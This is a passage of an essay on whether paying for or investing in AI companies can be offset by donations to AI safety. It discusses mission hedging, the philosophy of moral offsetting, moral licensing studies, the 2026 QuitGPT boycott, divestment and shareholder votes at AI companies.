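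The second step is much less certain. Nobody can measure a 2.5% chance that METR helps bring about a pause, and the person who estimated it acknowledged working there. If the 2.5% applies only when AI looks unacceptably dangerous, it must also be multiplied by the chance that AI will look that dangerous. If that chance is 50%, a donated dollar prevents $25 of spending instead of $50. If the 2.5% should instead be 0.025%, a donated dollar prevents only 50 cents of spending, and cancelling the $2.5 billion would take $5 billion in donations, as much as the whole investment.

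Nvidia's past returns are weak evidence about its future ones. Investors already know that demand for chips is growing, and the share price reflects what they expect. An investor may therefore earn no more than she would from other shares, or lose money, and have no extra profit to give away. She could still donate 1% of her savings, but she could do that while owning other shares, so the case for holding AI shares depends on the extra return.

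### Lobbying on the other side

In the same discussion, another participant replied that a donation may not have much more leverage than a company's own spending. If a dollar spent arguing for a pause prevents $50 of infrastructure, a dollar spent arguing against a pause might add a similar amount. The participant suggested 20 to 1 as a possible figure for company lobbying, and mentioned media campaigns as another way for companies to have a large effect with little money.

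The size of the donation depends on what fraction of an extra dollar companies spend on lobbying. Suppose they receive $2.5 billion from the investor and spend 1% of it, $25 million, on lobbying that is as effective per dollar as METR's work. That lobbying adds $1.25 billion of infrastructure spending, so the total she has to offset rises to about $3.7 billion. Her donation would have to rise from $50 million to about $75 million, or from 1% to 1.5% of her investment. If companies spent 20% on lobbying, she would have to donate about 11%.

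The reply is strongest against donating to groups that only lobby, because companies can outspend them and may have better access to politicians. The reply is weaker against donating to safety research, which companies have less reason to undo. The participant was also cautious because the harm from funding AI companies seemed certain, while the benefit of any particular charity was hard to judge from outside. For small investors, though, the harm isn't certain either, since much of the effect of buying shares depends on what other traders do.

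### Mission hedging

Another argument for holding AI shares is mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when a problem grows. If AI shares do well when AI advances quickly, and that is also when safety groups need money most, a donor who owns the shares will have more to give then. This argument works even if AI shares return no more than other investments on average.

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran modelled the strategy for charitable foundations in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). In an interview for AEA's *Mission insurance* (2019), she explained it with the example of a foundation that fights smoking and owns shares in a tobacco company. If the company gets advertising laws weakened, its share price rises, and the foundation has more money to fight back. If the company goes out of business, the foundation loses its investment but no longer needs the money,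 because it has achieved its aim.

Suppose the teacher has set aside $10,000 to donate to AI safety in five years. AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. She can hold bonds, which will be worth $10,000 either way, or AI shares, which will be worth $16,000 if AI advances quickly and $4,000 if it advances slowly. Each is worth $10,000 on average. Now suppose a donated dollar does three times as much good when AI is advancing quickly:

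| | AI advances quickly | AI advances slowly | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by each dollar | 3 | 1 | |
| Bonds | $10,000 | $10,000 | 20,000 |
| AI shares | $16,000 | $4,000 | 26,000 |

The shares do 30% more good, although she has no more money on average. Roth Tran's formula for the gain from moving a dollar from one asset to another shows why:

Gain = Cov(u, r₁ − r₂) + E(u) × E(r₁ − r₂)

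u is the good that one more donated dollar would do, r₁ is the return on the AI shares, and r₂ is the return on the bonds. E means the average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high at the same time. In the example, the average returns are equal, so the second term is zero. The covariance is 0.6, so the gain is 6,000 on $10,000. Over the five years, the average return on the shares could be 30 percentage points lower before the bonds became the better choice.

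In Roth Tran's model, a dollar must do more good when the problem is bigger. That is easy to believe for smoking. If an advertising campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit, the same spending helps 10,000 people in a country with a million smokers and 20,000 in a country with two million. This can also be true when each additional bit of damage is worse than the last, as when developers destroy the final piece of a species' habitat.

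For AI, the opposite might be true. If AI advances quickly, a grant for a four-year research project may arrive too late to matter, and donors who grew rich on AI shares may already have given safety groups more money than they can use. If each dollar does three times as much good when AI advances slowly, holding bonds still produces 20,000 units of good in the example, but holding the shares produces only 14,000. The teacher would then do better to avoid AI shares, or to donate now. Policy work may be different, because a frightening advance can make politicians ready to act within weeks, and an organisation with money in the bank can take advantage of that.

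AI share prices are also an imperfect measure of how fast AI is advancing. They can fall because interest rates rise, or because competition forces AI companies to charge less while their models keep improving. Share prices are a better measure for the tobacco foundation, because a cigarette company's profits depend directly on how many people smoke.

The simplest version of the model assumes that the investment doesn't make the problem worse. That is nearly true for a small investor who buys existing shares. On the 2026 estimates, buying $10,000 of existing shares would raise at most $500 for AI companies, and a $10 donation would offset that. The assumption is less true for someone who buys new shares that nobody else wants.

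Roth Tran doesn't recommend the strategy to everyone. Some donors would find it too distasteful, such as a foundation whose founder lost both parents to lung cancer, and some companies are too risky to hold in large amounts. A university, whose mission is education, has no special need for money when a problem such as climate change gets worse, so it has nothing to hedge. Similarly, the teacher will need her retirement savings whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so mission hedging gives her no reason to put them into AI. It applies only to money she has firmly decided to give away.

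## Whether a donation can make up for the contribution

Suppose the teacher keeps paying for Claude and gives $10 a year to AI safety, roughly what it might cost to cancel the harm. If that estimate is right, the world is no more dangerous than if she had done neither. But she has still paid a company whose work she thinks is dangerous, and it isn't obvious that the donation makes up for that. Philosophers have argued about this problem for years, mostly using flying and eating meat as examples.

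### Offsetting a flight

In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome (2012) separates the duty of goodness, which is to make the world better and is owed to no one in particular, from duties of justice, which are owed to particular people who have a right to what they are owed. For example, a surgeon who kills a visitor and uses the visitor's organs to save five patients makes the world better but wrongs the visitor.

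Broome thinks greenhouse gas emissions are unjust because people emit knowingly and mostly for their own benefit, while the poor and future generations suffer most of the harm. He estimates that a year of a rich person's emissions shortens other people's lives by a day or two in total. Such a person should therefore add no greenhouse gas to the atmosphere overall. They can do this cheaply by offsetting their emissions, which costs around $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or a few hundred dollars a year.

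Broome doesn't see this as compensation. To compensate her victims, an emitter would have to find each of them and know how much harm she had done, and she can do neither. If an offset works, it removes as much gas as she added, so she does no harm and has nobody to compensate. (He admits that it's hard to be sure the reduction she pays for really happens.)

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to other wrongs in *Ethics Offsets* (2015). In one example, a tourist wants to visit a dictatorship but worries that her spending will prop up the regime. She could go and give enough to opposition and humanitarian groups that the country's people would rather she did both than neither. Anyone who objects has to explain why she should stay at home despite their preference.

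Alexander was less sure about meat. On the figures he used, $10 to $50 of advertising persuades one person to be vegetarian for a year, so a meat-eater who spends $1,000 on advertisements persuades 20 to 100 people. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to persuade, but then anyone who had promised to convert at least two other people would have to give up meat instead. Alexander concluded that the practice was weird but ethical.

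### Different animals, the same atmosphere

Foerster (2019), in *Moral Offsetting*, describes Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities because he has calculated that this prevents as much suffering as he causes. The $200 helps other animals but does nothing for the ones he harms. A carbon offset seems better, because it can stop the extra warming before anyone suffers from it.

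Foerster counts a good act as moral offsetting only if the bad act still does harm when the two are combined. A parent who drops her daughter off at soccer practice and picks her up later isn't making up for abandoning her, because she never abandoned her. By the same reasoning, someone who perfectly offsets their carbon emissions does no harm and so has nothing to make up for.

In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, the philosopher Orri Stefánsson doubts that real carbon offsets are this clean, because the weather is very sensitive to small changes in the atmosphere. A Sunday drive might cause a flood in one place, and the offset might prevent a heatwave somewhere else years later. The driver would then have harmed some people and helped others, much like Jeff.

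Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply with the example of a lottery. A bag holds a numbered ball for each of 100 people, and the person whose number is drawn will suffer some harm. If someone shakes the bag just before the draw, there is a 99% chance that this changes who suffers, but each person's chance of being harmed is still 1 in 100. An act is reckless if it worsens someone's chances, given the evidence available at the time, and shaking the bag doesn't worsen anyone's chances.

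They also compare two people with motor boats. Meg's boat leaks a toxin into a river, and she runs a machine that removes the same amount from it. Greg's boat leaks the toxin into the same river, but he runs his machine in a different one. Meg doesn't increase the risk to the people downstream, but Greg does, and he can't easily justify this by pointing to the people he has helped on the other river.

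### Why extinction is a better case than carbon

For existential risk, the teacher is like Meg. If AI kills everyone, the victims are the same people whether her payment or somebody else's helped to cause the disaster. Stefánsson's point about floods and heatwaves therefore barely applies here. On the earlier figures, a year of her payments raises the risk of extinction by about 8 in a trillion. If her donation lowers it by as much, her payments and donation together make nobody more likely to die in an AI catastrophe.

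In another respect, speeding up AI is harder to make up for than emitting carbon. A driver can remove as many tonnes of gas as she emitted without knowing how much harm each one does. The teacher can't match her contribution this way, because safety researchers don't reverse the fraction of a second by which she sped AI up. They try to make AI less dangerous however fast it comes, which is more like building a sea wall than removing carbon from the air. So she has to estimate both how much harm her payments do and how much good her donation does. Broome rejects compensation partly because the harm is uncertain.

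### Donations that fail or come too late

A donation can fail without the donor having been reckless, just as a careful driver can have an accident. Whether she was reckless depends on what she could reasonably expect when she gave. But the payments she is trying to offset may do the most harm in the circumstances where her donation does the least good.

Suppose there is an even chance that making AI safe is easy or hard. If it's easy, her payments do 1 unit of harm and each $10 she gives does 2 units of good. If it's hard, her payments do 3 units of harm and her donation does nothing. The average harm is 2 units and the average good from $10 is 1 unit, so she would have to give $20 to break even in expectation. If she had assumed the problem was easy, she would have given $5.

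Timing matters more for AI than for carbon. Carbon dioxide can stay in the air for more than 1,000 years, so Barry and Cullity calculate that offsetting a year late leaves only about a thousandth of the harm. If a lifetime of emissions would take six months of life from other people, offsetting a year late reduces the loss to about four hours. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) argues that delay can still increase the risk.

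The danger from AI may be much more concentrated in time. Suppose the teacher's payments add risk evenly over the next five years, and nothing is left to prevent after that. A donation that takes effect a year late misses a fifth of the added risk, and one that pays for research that takes four years misses four-fifths. She can narrow the gap by donating in January for the year ahead. Her payments may also take a year or more to become computing power, which would narrow it further. Even so, a donation cannot help anyone after an extinction, whereas a late carbon offset still helps people who live later.

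### Lost jobs and creators' work

People also blame AI companies for harms other than existential risk. For example, an illustrator might lose commissions to image generators after a company trained one on her drawings without asking. Research into whether chatbots deceive people won't bring her customers back. It may make the illustrator safer, but the teacher has already counted that benefit against the danger she added.

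These harms can be large compared with a $10 donation. Suppose advanced AI permanently puts 10 million people out of jobs that pay $40,000 a year, and the teacher's annual subscription brings this forward by 0.025 seconds, the earlier guess for the whole field. Each worker loses about three thousandths of a cent, but together they lose about $320, which is more than she pays for Claude. Their former customers may save as much or more, so the world as a whole may not be poorer, but the workers still are.

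She is in Greg's position here. Stefánsson similarly argues that you don't make up for breaking Abel's window by mending Beatrice's bike. The teacher could buy worksheets from human illustrators or give to a fund for people who have lost their jobs, but she would probably still be helping different people from those she harmed. At best, then, a safety donation makes up for part of what she contributes to.

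### Paying to do wrong

A stricter objection is that people must not buy permission to do wrong, however much good the money does. *Moral Indulgences* (Chan and Crummett, 2019) names this practice after the medieval church's indulgences, which remitted punishment for sins in exchange for money.

Alexander tested his own idea on a hypothetical murder. At the time, he thought $3,340 given to the right charity would save a life. He imagined a millionaire who gives 100 times that, to be very sure of saving at least one person, and then kills a man he dislikes. Alexander struggled to say what was wrong with this, apart from the danger that less careful people might follow the example.

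By the time of *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), Alexander had come to agree with the philosopher Amanda Askell, who argued that a society in which people could wrong each other and then pay for it would be terrible to live in, and that a person with this habit would probably do more harm than one who tried to behave well. On this view, people could offset trivial wrongs at most. Alexander concluded that they could offset carbon emissions but not the nuclear bombing of a city.

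It's hard to say which wrongs a donation can make up for. If a large enough donation can make up for any wrong, it can make up for murder. But if some wrongs are too serious for any donation to make up for, there must be one that a donation can just make up for and another, only slightly worse, that no donation can. Buying a subscription looks trivial if it adds 8 in a trillion to the risk, but less trivial when considered as part of a project that might kill everyone.

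Foerster explains that Kant's ethics rules out most offsetting because being kind to one person doesn't make it acceptable to use another. Some theories based only on results also rule it out, since Jeff could both donate and give up meat. One of Alexander's readers made the same argument about flying, and thought that a traveller who buys an offset only if he flies is "negotiating with himself". Alexander replied that this reasoning leads to giving away everything. He prefers to set a generous limit on what he gives and spend the rest as he likes.

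The strict view is convincing about Jeff, if he wrongs the animals he eats. It's less convincing about the teacher's contribution to extinction, provided her donation works. Meg doesn't put the people downstream at any greater risk, so she isn't paying for permission to poison them.

But a donation can't remove every kind of complicity. On Langtry's view, a company acts on behalf of its shareholders, and it still does so however much they give to charity. A donation also doesn't stop an investor from hoping that her company will win the race. Offsetting therefore works better for a customer whose only fault is the effect of her money than for a shareholder.

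### Stopping someone else instead

How the donor reduces the risk may also matter. Barry and Cullity argue in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2021) that removing a risk can make up for imposing one, but paying someone else not to impose a risk usually can't. Suppose a boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a polluting trip and then takes the same trip himself. The river is no dirtier than if Ned had gone, but the boater has only replaced Ned's pollution with his own.

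Finding and repairing a dangerous flaw is like cleaning the river with the machine, while campaigning to make a company slow down is more like buying off Ned. On this view, the teacher couldn't make up for paying Anthropic by helping to delay OpenAI's next model.

Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, thinks this goes too far. In one of his examples, the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater and Ned would each add 100. The boater can remove 100 units for $100, or pay Ned $50 to stay home. If he spends $100 on removal, Ned still goes out and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned and spends the other $50 on removal, it ends up with 1,050. The people downstream would prefer the second option, but Barry and Cullity's rule forbids it.

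Berkey would let the boater combine the two methods, as long as he spends at least what it would cost to remove all his own pollution. This condition keeps him from saving money because of Ned's bad intentions. For the same reason, Berkey thinks people who offset carbon should pay what offsets would cost if everyone who ought to buy them did. By that standard, the teacher's $10 is probably too little, because the best safety projects would soon be fully funded if every subscriber gave.

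### Giving where it does the most good

Someone who cares only about results may find all of this irrelevant. Stefánsson calculates that the $6,000 it may cost to offset an American's lifetime emissions would save at most seven years of life in total. Giving the same sum to a malaria charity would save one or two people, usually young children with more than 50 years ahead of them. He concludes that people have more reason to give to the malaria charity, whatever they have emitted. Berkey agrees in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* that other reasons can outweigh the reasons to remedy one's own wrongs.

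For AI, the two approaches may lead to the same charity. On the earlier figures, a year's subscription to Claude causes about 0.06 expected deaths. If $10 cancels that, safety work saves a life for about $160, compared with $3,000 to $5,000 for malaria charities. The $160 figure is based on guesses, and the evidence for the malaria figure is much better. But anyone worried enough about AI to offset a chatbot subscription might well choose AI safety anyway.

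The disagreement is then about how much to give. If the aim is to offset one's contribution, a student with three subscriptions owes more than a millionaire who has never used AI and so owes nothing. If only results matter, people should give according to what they can afford and what the charity can do with it, and the $240 a year the teacher pays for Claude has no bearing on the amount.

One reply is that the teacher owes something to the people she puts at risk. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that she can have a stronger reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity, even if the offset meets only some of her duties to those people. Barry and Cullity add that if someone could remove a serious risk she imposes, spending the money on others doesn't excuse leaving it in place. But they accept that this doesn't justify paying and offsetting over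 a third option. For the teacher, that option would be to cancel Claude and donate the whole $240, so offsetting may clear her of recklessness without being the best thing she could do.

Jeffrey Ladish gave another reply in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*. A public donation shows other people that the donor cares enough to give something up, and it reminds her that she is contributing to a problem. This is a better argument for his dollar-for-dollar rule than for donating $10 a year, which shows very little commitment.

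Foerster suggests thinking of such donations more modestly, as part of what he calls moral triaging. Most people won't do everything they ought to, so they should start with whatever achieves the most for the effort. Giving $10 takes the teacher a minute, while cancelling would add hours to her work every week, so she should donate first and may never get round to cancelling. She doesn't have to claim that the donation makes her subscription acceptable.

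Foerster uses an account of praise on which a donor deserves less credit if she mainly wants a clear conscience, and more if she wants to protect people. If her motives are mixed, she may need to do more good to outweigh the same blame.

### Moral licensing

Offsetting could also backfire if people who have given feel entitled to behave worse afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. For *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked a few dozen students to write about themselves using positive, neutral or negative words, and then invited them to give to charity. Those who had used positive words offered $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 in the neutral group and $5.30 in the negative group.

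Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated the research with groups of 105 and 150 students and with 940 people online. They didn't find the effect in any of the three groups.

An experiment on shopping is closer to the teacher's case. In *Do Green Products Make Us Better People?*, Mazar and Zhong (2010) found that students who had bought environmentally friendly products were more likely to cheat and steal in a later task than students who had bought ordinary ones. In *Green Consumption Does Not Make People Cheat*, Urban, Bahník and Kohlová (2019) tested this three more times, with 1,274 people in total, and found little evidence of the effect.

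Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies and found that people behaved worse after doing or recalling something good, with an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If that estimate is right, and we randomly paired people who had just done or recalled something good with people who hadn't, the first person would behave worse in about 59 of 100 pairs, where 50 would mean no effect. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate the average. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, corrected for this with two methods, one of which reduced the estimate to 0.18 and the other to about zero.

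So moral licensing is probably weak, if it exists, though hour-long experiments are weak evidence of what a subscriber does over a year. Licensing would matter most to someone who gives just enough to offset her contribution. If the teacher donated $10 and then felt free to buy a second $20 subscription, her donation would be only about 60% of the amount needed to offset both, at the earlier rate of 3.5 cents per dollar. If she donated $240, she could spend almost $6,900 a year on chatbots before her donation fell short.

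### Offsets by laboratory staff

Some people have suggested that employees of AI companies offset their work by pledging part of their pay to AI safety. In one online discussion, a supporter thought that companies were spending about 1,000 times as much on making AI more capable as anyone spent on safety, and that a 10% pledge by all employees could bring the ratio down to 10 to 1. That is too optimistic, because pay is a small part of what AI companies spend. At MiniMax and Z.ai, pay was 15% to 23% of spending, so donating a tenth of it would bring the ratio to roughly 50 to 1. Another participant guessed that the average employee would have to give away about 100% of her salary.

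It's also unclear why salary should be the measure. Unlike a subscription, a salary is money the company pays out. An engineer contributes her work, and its effect depends on how good she is and who would have done the job instead.

Several participants disliked the idea altogether. Some said that nobody can offset building something that ends the world, or that putting a price on such work weakens the sense that people shouldn't do it, just as letting murderers pay a fee for their crimes would. The supporter answered that hardly anyone thinks the work is equivalent to murder, and that governments already charge companies for pollution and noise. The pollution comparison is fair for a small, known harm, but not for work that an engineer expects to bring a real chance of extinction.

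Another objection is that the donation may repeat the donor's mistake. Suppose an engineer joins Anthropic because she believes in its approach to safety, and then gives to charities that take the same approach. If the approach is wrong, her job and her donation both fail. She would do better to fund people who think she is mistaken, such as a group that wants her employer to slow down.

A pledge may also tie her more closely to the company. If she gives half her salary to a charity she loves, the charity loses that money when she resigns, so she has a reason to stay and do as she's told. One participant suggested that employees who want to resist this pressure should give almost everything they earn above about $100,000 to a random, ineffective charity. That would do little for AI safety, but an engineer with no use for the extra money would find it easier to refuse an order or leave.

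## Boycotts, divestment and shareholder votes

An engineer who resigns from Anthropic and a teacher who cancels her subscription may each have some effect, but neither alone can expect to slow AI down noticeably. A large group acting together can sometimes achieve more than its members would by acting separately.

If the teacher leaves while other customers are waiting for capacity, Anthropic can replace her revenue by selling her capacity to one of them. It would struggle to replace a million subscribers who left in the same month. At the earlier multiple of 20 times revenue, losing them would take $4.8 billion off the company's value. If the departures also convinced investors that growth was ending, and they valued Anthropic at 19 times revenue instead, it would lose about another $68 billion.

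A boycott can also embarrass a company in front of people it needs. Researchers with several job offers may avoid a company that their friends are boycotting. Politicians have little reason to care about one cancelled subscription, but a list of a million names suggests that many voters are angry. Shareholders can also act together formally by voting.

Boycotting a useful product is a waste if too few others join. One solution is for people to pledge to cancel once a set number of others, say 100,000, have made the same pledge. They also have to tell the company why they are leaving, because its accounts won't show whether they objected to the speed of AI development or to the price.

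### The QuitGPT campaign

Dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties started QuitGPT in late January 2026, according to *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, Attack of the Fanboy's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. They objected that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. They also objected that the US immigration agency, ICE, used a résumé-screening tool built on an OpenAI model.

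The organisers got the idea from a video by the marketing professor Scott Galloway. He argued that the effects of a fall in OpenAI's subscriber numbers could spread through the stock market, and that the threat of a downturn might influence Trump. So the boycott was aimed partly at Trump from the beginning.

Some people who left had more than one reason. Alfred Stephen, a freelance programmer in Singapore, was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding when he heard about Brockman's donation. When he cancelled, he answered "Don't support the fascist regime" to a survey question about what OpenAI could have done to keep him.

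By February 12, more than 17,000 people had signed up on the campaign's website. Later that month the campaign claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, a figure that nobody could independently verify, according to Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026).

In a later dispute over military AI, Anthropic wanted guarantees that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Trump administration refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", as KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports. Within hours, on February 27, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the contract had safeguards against such uses, but many people didn't believe it.

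QuitGPT's figures rose quickly after that, although they didn't always count the same thing:

| Date in 2026 | Number claimed | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February 12 | 17,000 | People who had cancelled or promised to stop using ChatGPT |
| Later in February | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel a subscription |
| Around March 1 | 1.5 million | People who had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT |
| Early March | 2.5 million | People who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott |
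| April | More than 4 million | Signatures on a petition |

News reports sometimes made these numbers sound more certain than they were. Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* (2026) describes the 2.5 million as people who had pledged to unsubscribe, but KTVU reported that some of them had only posted about the boycott. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) describes the four million as petition signers, but psstpsst's interview with the organisers in *Raving Against the Machine* says the campaign got that many people to cancel. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people cancelled.

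The best independent evidence comes from app data. On February 28, the day after OpenAI announced the deal, 295% more Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app than on the day before, according to Sensor Tower (2026). From then until March 3, daily uninstalls averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. Claude also overtook ChatGPT in US downloads. The reaction was real, but these percentages don't show how many people left. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription or stop someone from using the website.

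On March 2, OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would add protections against surveillance to the contract, according to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*. Aiden McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't think the deal was worth it, according to Outlook Business. Since customers, employees and the press all objected within a few days, it is hard to say how much the boycott contributed to the change. Changing a contract is also a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

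### ChatGPT after the boycott

QuitGPT's organisers thought OpenAI was vulnerable because it was losing market share and spending far more than it earned. "We can push OpenAI over the edge," they wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Don't Support Bootlickers'*. But investors were willing to cover the losses and committed another $122 billion in March.

OpenAI's app was already losing market share before the campaign began. Its share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Google's Gemini gained the most, rising from about 13% to 25%. The Pentagon deal came at the very end of that period, so it can explain almost none of the change.

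A smaller share of a growing market can still mean more customers. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time of the Pentagon dispute and nearly 1.2 billion by the third quarter of 2026, judging by the earlier figures for paying customers. By then, OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled in a year. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March and $1.25 trillion in November, although the campaign told The New Arab that it had reduced OpenAI's market value. OpenAI might have grown even faster without the boycott, but there is no good estimate of the difference.

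The boycott was probably too small to show up in those figures. Among all users, 8.5% were paying subscribers. If the same share of the four million signers were paying $20 a month and all of them cancelled, OpenAI lost about $20 million a quarter, or 0.2% of its third-quarter revenue. Signers may be more likely than most users to have a subscription, but even if all of them had been paying and had left, the loss would have been only 2.4%.

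The more basic problem for anyone worried about AI acceleration is that QuitGPT's main complaint was about Trump, ICE and the Pentagon, not the speed of AI. Euronews (2026) reports that the campaign recommended Gemini and Claude, along with some smaller services, such as Lumo and Confer, that it described as more private or open-source. Many who left ChatGPT moved to Claude, so any subscription fees they took with them stayed in the industry.

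If all four million signers had instead been paying customers and had given up paid AI from every frontier company for a year, they would have delayed AI development as a whole by about 28 hours. This assumes the earlier guess of 0.025 seconds per subscriber.

### Costs of a boycott

The historian Rutger Bregman argued for joining QuitGPT in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, partly on the grounds that it takes only ten seconds. Switching to another chatbot does take about that long. But a boycott meant to slow AI down has to include all the leading products, and giving them all up is a much bigger sacrifice.

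Suppose Claude saves the teacher three hours a week over a 36-week school year. If she values her time at $30 an hour, cancelling would lose her time worth about $3,240 a year and save her $240 in fees. On the earlier estimate, a $10 donation might offset the harm done by her payments. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too low, she would do better to keep the subscription and give $1,000. Cancelling makes sense for her only if she thinks it is wrong to pay at all, or expects her example to persuade others.

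People who stop using AI also learn less about it. A campaigner who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may tell a legislator that these systems can't do something they now do every day, and lose the legislator's trust. She can read about new models or watch a colleague use one, but she would learn much more by testing one on work she understands. This lost knowledge matters most for safety researchers, journalists and officials. Most other people can probably keep up by spending an hour with a new model every few months.

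Time spent on a boycott might also do more good elsewhere. A volunteer who spends an evening persuading ten people to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions reduces the company's revenue by at most $2,400 a year. If she spent the evening campaigning for a law that limits how fast companies can release models, she probably wouldn't change whether it passed, but if she did, the law would apply to every company and all its customers.

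However, boycotts and political work don't always compete. Caswell (2026) reports in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that by June, QuitGPT was complaining about OpenAI's power and future ambitions as the company considered a stock market listing. QuitGPT's organisers have also started an election campaign, *Bleeding the Future*. With a coalition of more than 50 groups, they are asking politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund co-founded by Brockman that they say wants to destroy AI regulation. If the campaign helps to elect people who will regulate AI, it could do far more to slow development than the cancellations did. The boycott gave the organisers publicity and a list of supporters for starting this campaign, and that may be its main effect on the speed of AI.

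### Divestment from South Africa and from polluters

Divestment, the investor's version of a boycott, means selling or declining to hold a company's shares or bonds on moral grounds. In the best-known case, universities, churches and public pension funds in the 1970s and 1980s sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined how share prices changed when politicians and shareholders pressed companies to leave South Africa, when pension funds divested, and when companies left. They found little discernible effect on the value of companies with South African operations or on South Africa's own markets, and concluded that investors saw the boycott as a "sideshow".

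Their result fits Berk and van Binsbergen's theory. But like the FTSE4Good result, it is weak evidence against a multiplier near 1, which would also change the price only slightly.

Share prices also don't measure the campaign's influence on politics. In 1986, the US Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa over President Reagan's veto, after students and churches had spent years making apartheid an American political issue. Lenders also put pressure on South Africa in 1985, when Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and South Africa's government suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. The banks were worried mainly about unrest and losing their money, but the episode shows that lenders who refuse to renew loans can do a borrower much more harm than shareholders who sell to someone else.

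If divestment does make capital more expensive, the company may behave worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2022) found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavy polluters polluted more when their capital became more expensive. Companies that were already clean improved very little when theirs became cheaper, since they had little pollution left to cut. One explanation is that a company short of money prefers projects that pay off quickly. A polluter can earn money at once by running an old plant harder, whereas a cleaner plant might take ten years to pay for itself.

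An AI company under the same pressure might cut safety testing, because a new product brings in revenue this quarter and safety research may never bring in any. But training a frontier model is also an expensive project that pays off later, so the company might postpone that too. Divestment could therefore make an AI company both slower and more careless. Someone who mainly wants society to have more time might accept that, but it would be a bad trade-off for someone who mostly fears a reckless release.

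### Voting instead of selling

A shareholder who dislikes what a company is doing can also keep her shares and vote for change. Economists call selling "exit" and voting "voice". *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two using a model in which each company can produce cleanly or use a cheaper method that harms other people.

Divestment puts pressure on a company by lowering its share price. Managers who want a high price will change their methods only if the fall costs shareholders more than clean production would. The fall may be too small to do this, because other investors buy the cheap shares.

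Voice works differently because each shareholder votes on the whole company's conduct. In a simplified form of the model, she votes for the clean method if:

λ × (H − C) > s × C

H is the harm the clean method prevents, and C is its total cost to shareholders. She owns a share s of the company, and λ is how much she cares about a dollar of other people's money compared with a dollar of her own.

Suppose delaying a model would cost a company's shareholders $1 billion and prevent $1.5 billion of harm to others. A teacher who owns a billionth of the company would lose $1. If she cares only a thousandth as much about a stranger's dollar as about her own, she values the net benefit of $500 million at $500,000, so she votes for the delay. If the delay would prevent only $0.9 billion of harm, she votes against it, because shareholders would lose more than others would gain. So a majority of shareholders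 who care even slightly about other people will choose what is best overall.

Her vote is very unlikely to decide the result, but that reduces both sides of the comparison equally, so it affects whether voting is worth the trouble but not which way she should vote. If most shareholders are purely selfish, however, they will vote down the clean method, and Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that boycotts and divestment then do more good than shareholder votes.

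The argument for shareholder votes depends on several assumptions that are doubtful for AI. Shareholders have to agree roughly on how much harm a delay would prevent, but some think that speeding AI up will save millions of lives, and they could vote against a delay with a clear conscience. The company's delay also has to prevent the harm. If a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime, the delay may prevent almost none. Index funds own shares in most of the large AI companies, so in theory the same investors could vote for a delay at all of them, but not at OpenAI while it remained unlisted.

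Most importantly, small shareholders need enough votes to win, and management has to obey the result.

### Votes at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

Shareholders in American companies can usually put proposals to a vote, but most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore even one that wins a majority. Proposals about AI have not come close to a majority at major AI companies. In December 2023, about 21% of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal by the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on misinformation from generative AI. A year later, about 36% supported a proposal for a report on where Microsoft gets its AI training data.

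Similar proposals on misinformation won roughly a sixth of the votes at both Alphabet and Meta in 2024. Those totals understate support among ordinary shareholders, because the founders hold special shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so more than two-fifths of the remaining votes were in favour. At Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 51%, more than a third of the remaining votes were in favour.

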